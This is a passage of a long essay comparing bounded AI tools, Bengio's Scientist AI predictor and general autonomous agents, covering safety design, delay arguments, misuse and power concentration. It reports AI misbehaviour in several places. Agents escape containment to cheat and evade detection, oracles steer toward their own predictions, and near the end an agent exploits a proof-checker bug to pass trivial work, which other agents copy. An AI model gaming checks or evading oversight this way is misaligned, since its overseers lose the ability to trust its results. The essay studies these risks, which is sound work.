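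Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence could stop ageing, which would leave only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and raise the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

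(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the same formula would put the break-even risk at one in three.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Aguirre proposes launching later, if at all, so the important question is how much safety each year of waiting adds. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research organisation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that is a ten-year wait, during which about one in thirteen of the people now alive would die at current rates.

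The following figures assume that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during a ten-year wait, which favors launching early. If launching in 2030 carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting would save more of the people alive today as long as it cut the risk below about 13%. If the initial risk were 50%, waiting would have to cut it below about 46%. If it were 5%, even removing the risk completely would save fewer people than would die during the wait. People who disagree about waiting may therefore agree on how many people would die in the meantime but disagree about how dangerous the first systems would be.

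Bostrom's fuller models give similar results. The best delay is usually under ten years. It is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress, or when people care less about the distant future, since centuries of extra life then count for less. If waiting hardly improves safety, it is usually best to launch early, although at the most extreme levels of risk it is best never to launch.

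The harm from waiting for AGI also depends on what bounded systems achieve in the meantime. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting fifty years might then make sense, because it would lead to no more deaths among people alive today than waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Still, evidence that specialised tools are good at medicine would strengthen the case for both the tools and waiting. These tools could also make the wait more dangerous, for example by helping more people make biological weapons.

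Bostrom and Aguirre disagree most about when safety research will make progress. Bostrom expects the fastest gains just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it in the research. He suggests that, under many assumptions, developers should move quickly to that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This plan assumes they can safely contain the system while they study it. Aguirre would not let them build it, because he thinks nobody could control it. His plan therefore requires researchers to make most of the progress with weaker systems, but if Mateusz is right, bounded systems can help with only part of the work. Neither has strong evidence about how fast safety would improve under his plan.

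All these calculations count only people alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, because many people also care about later generations, who would never exist after a catastrophe. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Nobody has asked them, and he would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk. Bostrom replied, in a comment on the LessWrong version of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he doesn't endorse this narrow view all things considered and was working out what one part of ethics implies. In 2003 he argued that, on a view that counts future people, very long delays can be worthwhile if the delays make extinction less likely.

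Counting future people greatly strengthens Aguirre's argument, but the argument still assumes that waiting is reversible. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He also warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively when it ended. In either case, people would lose the option that waiting was supposed to preserve.

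### A controllable tool serves whoever holds it

Even if a limit on ability works perfectly, the tool still does what its user wants. Mateusz's list of forbidden abilities would prevent the laboratory assistant from manipulating people or escaping, but it would not stop a poisoner from using the assistant. He could not simply add toxicology to the list, because the assistant has to recognise poisonous molecules to avoid them.

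Specialised design tools can be dangerous even though they are narrow. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, reported changing a model that normally penalised candidate drugs for predicted toxicity so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within hours, the model had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly poisonous, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the exercise showed that designing such molecules can be easy, but not how hard the remaining steps would be.

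Someone who wants a chemical weapon today needs money, a team of chemists, and some way to persuade the team to do something plainly illegal. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre worries that AI tools will provide the chemists' expertise without their reluctance to do wrong. He thinks developers could largely prevent this by improving current safeguards, as long as they control who has access to their models. If they publish a powerful model for anyone to download and modify, users can remove the safeguards, so he would restrict what developers may release.

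The best experiment on how much AI helps beginners with laboratory biology used general chatbots. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

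The people with AI did get further through most of the steps. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

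This is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about December 2026, because the models have improved so much. We can also infer little from it about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills the beginners lacked and are the people most able to use a specialised design tool. For them, a better design might remove one of the few remaining obstacles.

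The general route could reduce some of this misuse. A protein model has no information about why someone wants a protein, whereas a general system can ask, and refuse if the answer makes no sense. Bostrom also hopes that a superintelligence on humanity's side would help counter new biological weapons. These benefits depend on who controls the system. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety filters, and a government or a thief with a copy of the model could presumably run it without them too. The defence would also have to be ready before the first serious attack.

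Other harms would remain on either route. Police forces have used narrow systems for facial recognition and for predicting who will reoffend, and Relins and Birks cite research showing that such systems have done harm. The police were using them for their intended purpose, and a more general system would not by itself make a police force fairer. Relins and Birks expect general models to be harder to keep in check, because an officer can give one a new task just by writing a prompt, whereas each narrow tool is slow and expensive to build, which gives auditors time to keep up.

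General autonomous systems would also make misuse worse by doing more of the work. Someone who gets a molecule from a design tool still has to buy materials, run the reactions and fix what goes wrong. An agent that can plan the whole project, direct the equipment and hire people who don't know the project's purpose would replace accomplices as well as experts. The agent's owner could prevent this only by building in refusals that users cannot remove.

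### Concentration of power

A tool can also give its rightful owner too much power. Keep The Future Human warns that AI could concentrate power in a few companies, in governments, or in the AI systems themselves. Aguirre's first remedy is to avoid building AGI or superintelligence, because such systems can replace whole groups of people. The argument remains strong even if researchers learn to make superintelligence perfectly obedient. An obedient general system would let a ruler manage with far fewer programmers, officers and officials than narrow tools require, and so with fewer people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist.

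A superintelligence with good values of its own might refuse the ruler too. But then people would have to trust its judgment, because the same independence would let it refuse reasonable orders. Supporters of the general route therefore cannot fully claim both that people will remain in control and that the system will protect the public from whoever controls it. Aguirre doesn't rule out building such a system once people understand how to do it safely.

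However, limits on what AI systems can do could also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement apparatus could push the future in a more totalitarian direction. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into the military, which has less democratic oversight and where AI might help somebody stage a coup. Restricting who may download powerful models, as Aguirre proposes, also strengthens the companies that keep them.

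Aguirre acknowledges this tension. He doubts that free release would spread power very far, noting that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He suggests publicly owned or non-profit developers, payments to the people whose data trains the models, a public fund that holds shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. The Foresight Institute's scenario includes funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. Avoiding concentration of power is the second principle of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for controllable AI tools.

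Governments could adopt most of these measures on either route, but would probably find it easier on the bounded one, where companies still depend on workers who can strike and citizens who pay taxes on their wages. That advantage may shrink if, as Aguirre expects, AI displaces a great many workers over a period of years even without AGI.

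## A general predictor with no goals of its own

Aguirre and Mateusz would give up some abilities, or some combinations of them, to make AI safer. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, thinks developers can keep most of the ability if they remove agency instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a general predictor trained to estimate what is true rather than to cause any outcome. Someone could ask it about proteins, elections or another AI system's plans, and it would reply with a probability.

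In Aguirre's terms, this system has strong generality and intelligence but weak autonomy. The same is true of a chatbot that only answers, which Bengio doesn't think is safe enough. Developers first train the chatbot to imitate human writing, which includes examples of people lying and protecting themselves, and then reward it for answers that people approve of. Either stage could give it goals that nobody chose, and those goals could shape its answers even if it can only answer. Agents can also act on such goals. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

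Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two and increasing the third. It defines goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence favours it. A chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it acquires a slight preference if its developers count one class of image twice.

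In 2025 Bengio and colleagues listed three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build a safe superintelligence. Mateusz would not use bounded systems for most of the work on building a safe superintelligence, but Bengio thinks a predictor without goals is the right system to help with it.

The 2025 paper made its case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the central component. The system would rewrite its training texts as claims that somebody made, train a predictor on them, and decide whether to release each answer.

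### Texts as claims that somebody made

Most writing mixes facts with opinions, mistakes and sales talk. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a program sort every record before training, a step they call contextualisation. The program would label direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results as facts. It would rewrite nearly everything else as a statement of who said it and when. "This enzyme works at 60 °C" might become "A supplier's 2025 catalogue stated that this enzyme works at 60 °C", which is true even if the enzyme doesn't work at that temperature.

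Fornasiere and colleagues explain the benefit by supposing that someone floods the internet with pages saying the Earth is flat. A model trained to continue text would become more likely to generate that claim, while a predictor trained on contextualised records would mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

The chemist still needs to know whether the enzyme works, and the catalogue doesn't settle that. The answer is a latent variable, meaning that the data do not record it directly and the predictor has to infer it. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed X, Bengio and colleagues require the system to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. This trains the predictor to judge claims as well as to predict what people say. The chemist could then ask separately how likely an expert is to recommend the enzyme and how likely it is to work.

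### Approximating a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian posterior is the probability you get by combining a starting estimate, called the prior, with the evidence. Suppose the chemist starts with a 10% chance that the enzyme works at 60 °C. She thinks the supplier would claim it does 90% of the time if the enzyme worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. Out of 1,000 enzymes, 100 would work, and the supplier would make the claim for 90 of those and for 270 of the 900 that don't work. So the catalogue raises her estimate to 90 out of 360, or 25%. If an equally reliable second supplier tested the enzyme independently and made the same claim, her estimate would rise to 50%. If the second supplier only copied the first catalogue, her estimate should stay at 25%, which is one reason to keep track of sources.

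The predictor would estimate such probabilities for any definite statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Its prior would cover possible causal models, which are programs that describe what causes what in the world, and would favour those with short descriptions. No computer could do the full calculation, so a neural network would approximate it. Training would adjust the network to lower a score called the training objective, which Bengio and colleagues require to reach zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

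With this design, more computing power should bring the answers closer to the posterior, making the system more accurate and safer. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof or possible reasons why an enzyme loses its shape. The predictor would assign each a probability, and the system would average over several such explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer need not be trustworthy, as long as the predictor that evaluates its proposals is neutral. Drexler separates planners from critics for much the same reason. People can also inspect the explanations, although a network may represent things that the explanations leave out. Bengio and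 colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved this problem.

They call the predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If every paper about an enzyme relied on the same contaminated sample, its posterior would probably be wrong.

### Why training must ignore what answers cause

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to correctly predict his team's World Cup result. He can do so by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A predictor would have a similar incentive if its developers checked each answer against what happened afterwards and rewarded it for being right. It could then score well by understanding the world or by changing the world to match its answers.

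Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive. Developers fix the dataset before training starts and score answers only by how well they match the posterior that this dataset supports. They may not reward, penalise or select a predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. This rules out rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users or an agent for finishing a task. It even rules out rewarding answers for leading to cures, because a reward for any outcome could teach the predictor to steer towards it.

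The rule also limits what developers can do after release. If a company released two versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often, it would be selecting a predictor partly by its effects. The company could add its observations to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Suppose a public forecast that a bank will fail could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The system would query the predictor for the probability of failure if the public forecast were 5%, and again if it were 80%. Either forecast might prove accurate once announced. Separate code, which people can read and audit, would choose between them by explicit rules. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions remains an open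 problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, if the prior and the past give no reason to distinguish two possible futures, then swapping them should make no difference. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The announced forecast sets the chance of moving up, anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore push the number towards +10 without being inaccurate.

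A predictor that satisfied the definition could not do this, because up and down are mirror images. If it pushed the number up towards +10 from below, it would have to push equally hard down towards −10 from above. It could still hold the number near zero, since that treats both directions alike, so the definition blocks only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues apply the definition to the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors by accident. They admit that the definition is hard to verify by testing a system's answers.

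### The guardrail calculation

A predictor that has no preference about outcomes has no preference against harm either, and would tell a poisoner which recipe is most likely to work. So before releasing an answer, the system asks the predictor two further questions: how likely is a particular harm if the system answers, and how likely is it if the system abstains? People decide in advance which harm to ask about. The system then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where

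log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose the harm has probability 0.002 if the system answers and 0.001 if it abstains. The log-odds are about −6.21 and −6.91, so answering raises them by about 0.69. The system withholds the answer if this increase reaches a threshold that people have set. It would withhold the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and release it at a threshold of 1.

An excess of 0.69 means that the answer doubles the odds of harm. Since the rule looks at relative changes, it can treat small and large risks in surprising ways:

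| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Chance if it answers | Excess log-odds | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.41 | Release | Release |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Withhold | Release |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 1.10 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Withhold | Release |

With a threshold of 1, the system would block an answer that adds two chances in a million and release one that adds ten in a hundred. Designers who cared about total harm would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

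LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working, but it estimates a 30% chance of serious harm if the system releases that figure, so the system withholds it. The guardrail could stop some of the misuse that limits on ability cannot, but only if the predictor's estimate of the harm is high enough to trigger it.

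The comparison assumes that saying nothing is the safe option. That may not be true in a hospital, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects added up, they would multiply the odds by about 55 and raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.05. The designers would therefore need to limit total risk and show that individual decisions keep within that limit.

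### What the safety theorem proves

The guardrail relies on the same predictor it guards. If the predictor consistently underestimated the harm of its own dangerous answers, the guardrail would approve them. The safety theorem puts an upper limit on how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would together raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training scores, then consider what share of each band is dangerous before training and by what factor training could increase that share. Under their theorem, the probability of having a dangerous predictor at any step of training is at most the largest starting share multiplied by the largest factor. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous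 in any band, and training could make dangerous predictors at most 100 times more common, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes only a few lines. The result is reassuring only under the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare in every band and that training does not favour them much.

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would be rare because it would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. For that harm to occur, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the dangerous direction. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making every one would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

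Independence is very unlikely in a neural network, which uses the same learned features in many situations. A network that underestimates the harm of flattery in one conversation will probably underestimate it in most of them, so one flaw could cause thousands of matching errors. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in an appendix: dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training score. They therefore require training to include enough questions about safety for such errors to worsen the score noticeably. This should help, but it doesn't show how rare the dangerous predictors are.

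Consequence-invariance supports the other assumption. If no reward depends on what answers cause, training does not directly favor predictors that cause harm. Such predictors could still become more common by accident, for instance if a feature that improves accuracy also makes a certain kind of harm look unlikely. The argument is fairly convincing against the worry that training will reward scheming, but weaker against such accidents.

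Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. The starting share is particularly hard to measure because it concerns untrained networks that score as well as trained ones, and almost no untrained network does. Researchers could refute the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare by searching a band and finding many, but they could not prove it by finding none.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that training leaves the dangerous share nearly unchanged. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system eventually will be too. But this argument gives no assurance about a predictor that is still some distance from the posterior, as any real one will be.

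The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, because it measures danger by the posterior and not by what actually happens. If nothing in the data suggests that a new solvent is toxic, the posterior will not reflect the danger. Nor does the theorem cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, perhaps by removing the guardrail, or show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe. Bengio and colleagues also leave out hostile inputs and groups of predictors that interact.

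### Could a predictor keep up with agents?

Unlike human scientists, Scientist AI would not run experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, the system would average over them, with no drive to find out which is right. It might therefore fall behind agents that can investigate for themselves.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied that accurate predictions are enough to design good experiments. Suppose the chemist's enzyme stops working after an hour, and she thinks acid and heat are equally likely causes. She could neutralise the acid and see whether the enzyme keeps working. The predictor gives this a 90% chance if acid is the cause and 10% if heat is. She could instead double the dose, in which case the predictor gives the enzyme a 60% chance of continuing to work if acid is the cause and 50% if heat is. If the enzyme kept working, the first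 experiment would raise the probability of acid from 50% to 90%, and the second only to about 55%. A short program could compare hundreds of experiments this way, and the predictor would need no preference among them.

In an appendix to the July paper, Bengio and colleagues write that people or auditable code can carry out actions, such as running the experiment, while the predictor only predicts. The system may search databases, run simulations or call other tools on three conditions. The tool must help the system answer the current question more accurately, its output must reach the predictor only as information, and the predictor must not learn to steer the world through its tool use. New documents must first go through contextualisation. A trained component may choose which tools to use if its developers define success as more accurate prediction, not as an effect on the world.

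This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor cannot gather information. It is less convincing as an argument that the whole system would be as capable as an agent. An agent can attempt a task thousands of times and learn which steps lead to success, but consequence-invariance forbids training the predictor that way. The predictor can be trained on records of what others tried, but it would lack whatever advantage agents gain from choosing their own experience.

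Bengio has since said that the predictor could become an agent itself. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that one could ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then use the answers to choose actions. He expects similar mathematics to show that this is safe. The appendix, however, places full agents outside the paper's scope, and the theorem's argument about rare errors gives little assurance when an agent's search can find those errors. If the predictor wrongly rated one dangerous plan in 10,000 as safe, an agent that considered a million dangerous plans would find about 100 of these mistakes, and might choose one of those plans if it also looked best for the user's goal.

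Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because companies would presumably be investing in it if it were. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy competing to try a different method. The July paper argues that a predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns from the same text, but does not test this.

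### What LawZero still has to build

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the July paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. LawZero has not yet published results from a trained Scientist AI to support this. The one experiment in LawZero's *Research* list tested whether existing language models could detect when researchers changed the models' internal activity. The models could, often perfectly, which suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is in training. The experiment did not test whether the new training method works.

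Important parts of that method still lack an algorithm. Bengio and colleagues say what contextualisation must achieve but not how a program would do it for billions of documents. They describe the properties the training objective needs and sketch a possible structure, but haven't shown that it meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance. They also leave designers to define the harmful event, which they call a very difficult question.

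They propose testing the idea first on an existing language model. Researchers could train it further on contextualised data and see whether it becomes more honest or reasons better, and check whether its answers stay the same when they rephrase or translate a question. But the safety argument only covers a predictor trained from a random network, because an existing model may already have learned to imitate human goals. That makes a full-scale version expensive. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million, according to Wiblin's summary, and would need billions for a model as large as the leading ones. In July it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components.

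*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026). If the guardrail works, companies could make their general agents safer without replacing them. But the guardrail would have to judge actions chosen by systems that may be more capable than it is and may learn which actions it approves.

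## The case for general autonomous systems

Bengio would not let a predictor learn by trial and error in the world, as agents do. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considers this kind of restriction a serious handicap. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues partly from commercial demand, since most people would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it. He also argues that agents will outperform tools even at prediction and advice, the tasks tools are built for.

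### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen argues that learning depends on many small choices, such as which parts of a question deserve more of a system's limited computing power, which training examples will teach it the most, and what to measure next when the existing data run out. The methods that teach a system to act can also teach it to make these choices, so it should need less data and computation than a system that takes whatever its designers give it.

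Choosing each test after seeing the last result can make an experiment much more precise. Suppose the chemist knows that an enzyme stops working somewhere between 36 and 100 °C, and she can run six tests, each of which shows whether it works at one temperature. If she fixes all six temperatures in advance, she can do no better than space them evenly, which divides the 64-degree range into seven intervals of about 9 °C. If she picks each temperature after seeing the last result, she can halve the range with every test, narrowing it from 64 °C to 1 °C. This is about nine times as precise with the same number of tests.

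Real tests are noisy, so the gains are usually smaller. Branwen cites statistical work in which adaptive designs can improve on splitting effort evenly by 50% or more, and notes that researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop it early.

However, the chemist's rule fits in a few lines of code and sets only the next temperature. A bounded service could follow it, as could the short program that Bengio and colleagues would use to compare experiments. Branwen counts almost any learned choice as a form of agency, including attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weighs different parts of its input. AlphaFold uses attention, but this doesn't raise concerns that it will start taking actions such as ordering DNA.

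So his examples are good evidence against fixed procedures, but weaker evidence for autonomy in the outside world. That kind of autonomy helps most when nobody can list the useful choices beforehand. In the river project, the most informative thing to look at might be the current or a bottling plant's accounts. An agent that is free to look at either has an advantage over a program that can only choose the next temperature.

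### The superset proof

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves like a tool. Every policy open to a tool, meaning every rule for what to do in each situation, is therefore open to an agent as well. If *V* measures how well a policy performs, *T* is the set of policies open to the tool, and *A* is the larger set open to the agent, then

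(highest *V* in *A*) ≥ (highest *V* in *T*).

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policies in the two sets, and developers only get the policy that training finds. Suppose ten of the million policies in the agent's set beat the best tool. A thousand random tries would find one of those ten only about 1% of the time. Training works much better than random guessing, but a larger set still takes more searching. Branwen therefore adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and a long enough horizon to benefit from its exploration.

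Genewein and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of the assumptions built into a system. These assumptions narrow what the system can learn, so it learns faster from less data, but they also put a ceiling on its performance that extra computing power cannot raise. If they are right, performance measurements should show narrow systems doing better when data or computing power is scarce, and general ones doing better when both are plentiful.

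The proof also ignores the cost of training. Branwen writes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though he considers it the least bad way to learn to control something complex. An agent that needs a hundred times as much trial and error to do slightly better may not be worth building, especially if the trials use real chemicals.

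The proof also gives no assurance of safety, because *V* measures only performance at the task. If the most effective way to clean the river involves bribing an inspector, the agent's set of policies includes doing so. By the same reasoning that makes the agent's best policy at least as good as the tool's, its most harmful policy is at least as harmful as the tool's most harmful one.

The comparison also isn't quite right, because the chemist and her tool together can do things that an agent without hands can't. The proof applies only if the agent can do whatever she does or hire somebody who will. The proof also favours autonomy but not generality, since a narrow agent that runs a fermentation tank can also do everything that a narrow advisory program can.

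### Whether general AI must be an agent

Genewein and colleagues argue that, in theory, AGI doesn't have to be agentic. An oracle, a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own, might be superintelligent at this. But human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers are under pressure to do without it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the systems with the largest effects to be fully autonomous agents. This is mainly a forecast about what people will find useful, and an oracle could still match an agent on any particular question.

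They then describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once. None strictly requires a single autonomous agent, and Drexler's and Bengio's proposals suggest what a more bounded version of each might look like.

| Pathway | How ability would grow | A possible bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | A very large predictor that only answers |
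| New methods | Researchers replace today's designs or ways of training | Training that rewards accuracy and ignores consequences |
| Groups of systems | Many AGI systems work together like a company or a market | Drexler's services, with people choosing among plans |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | Services that improve other services while people decide what to deploy |

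Autonomy probably matters most for the last pathway, recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues think this improvement could be explosive, particularly if systems can improve themselves across many abilities without human help. They also say that it could taper off fairly quickly, and that there is no historical precedent for forecasting it.

The argument from groups is harder to dismiss, because it holds even if no single system becomes much cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of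 people alive.

An organisation of that size might do research that no human institution could match. But Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether copies of one model would be varied enough to become much more intelligent as a group. The copies would also have to wait for experiments, because adding more agents doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. The group pathway also overlaps with the bounded route. Genewein and colleagues, citing Drexler, suggest that a superintelligent group could emerge from a market in AI services and tools without anyone designing it.

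### Dangerous plans from harmless tools

Some critics of the bounded route argue that tools are less safe than they look. If they are right, people who choose tools give up capability for less protection than they expect.

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. Google Maps searches an existing network of roads, but a system that finds a cure for cancer would have to invent its own options, and to do that better than people it would have to be capable of original research. He compared this to Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists spent about thirty years on the mathematics and programming needed to solve any position in twenty moves, and nobody could have done this just by running an ordinary human planning method faster.

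Yudkowsky also thought that "show the user the plan" was much vaguer than it sounds. A tool that explains its plans needs a way to measure how good an explanation is. If the measure is how closely the user's beliefs match the facts, the system can score well by changing the facts to fit what the user already believes.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) develops this problem further. A plan to end a disease may consist of thousands of steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, so whoever chooses among plans depends almost entirely on the summaries. If the score accounts for the chance that people will change their minds halfway, the best-scoring plans will be ones that people never want to stop, or can't stop until it is too late. High-scoring plans will also tend to bring people back to the system for more advice, because most plans go better with a superintelligence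 overseeing them.

Some readers of Armstrong's essay replied that a tool need not consider how people will react to its report. It could work out which plans would score best if somebody carried them out, and then list them accurately. This is a good answer to the worry about seductive summaries, but the list would still include harmful plans like Wei Dai's imagined cure for cancer, which involved deceiving anyone who got in the way.

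In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom traces the danger to the search for a plan. He grants that people could confine an oracle fairly easily and that some answers take little effort to check. But a powerful search may satisfy the stated criteria in unintended ways. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

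Bostrom also saw a risk during the search itself. A sophisticated program has to manage its own search, for example by deciding which possibilities to examine first. In doing so, it might find that more hardware would help and take steps to get some before anyone has seen a report. Branwen adds that a tool strong enough to be worth having must be able to find the kind of creative plans that worried Bostrom.

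All this reduces the safety advantage of tools over agents but doesn't reverse it, because an agent can find the same harmful plan and is free to carry it out. Armstrong thought a tool was slightly safer than an unrestricted agent, "but not by much". He was assuming a superintelligence whose reasoning people couldn't follow, so the gap may be wider for weaker or more transparent systems.

Genewein and colleagues raise a similar problem for oracles. They regard an oracle that keeps answering questions about the same world as already an agent, whose actions are pieces of text. It has an incentive to make its own predictions come true, and it can benefit from leading users to ask easier questions. Bengio and colleagues designed consequence-invariant training to remove such incentives, so the objection is much weaker against a predictor trained as they propose. But Bostrom's objection still applies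 if somebody uses that predictor to search through a million plans.

### Could a general system be the safer one?

General systems may also have a safety advantage, because no specification can cover everything and a general model can infer some of what is left out. If asked to clear plastic from a river, for example, it can infer that the fish should survive. Urbina and colleagues' drug-design model, by contrast, searched for poisons as readily as for medicines.

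The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an early version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He found it implausible that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and still cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker has since offered further reasons to think AI might not be so dangerous, which *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) disputes. Pinker has largely been right on the narrower point about understanding, since language models usually understand what people mean even when the instruction is badly worded.

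A system can understand a goal without pursuing it. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and set out in 2012, intelligence can serve almost any goal, including a harmful one. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, whether he denied the thesis, Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice".

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers set a group of agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, so at least part of the group could tell that this was cheating.

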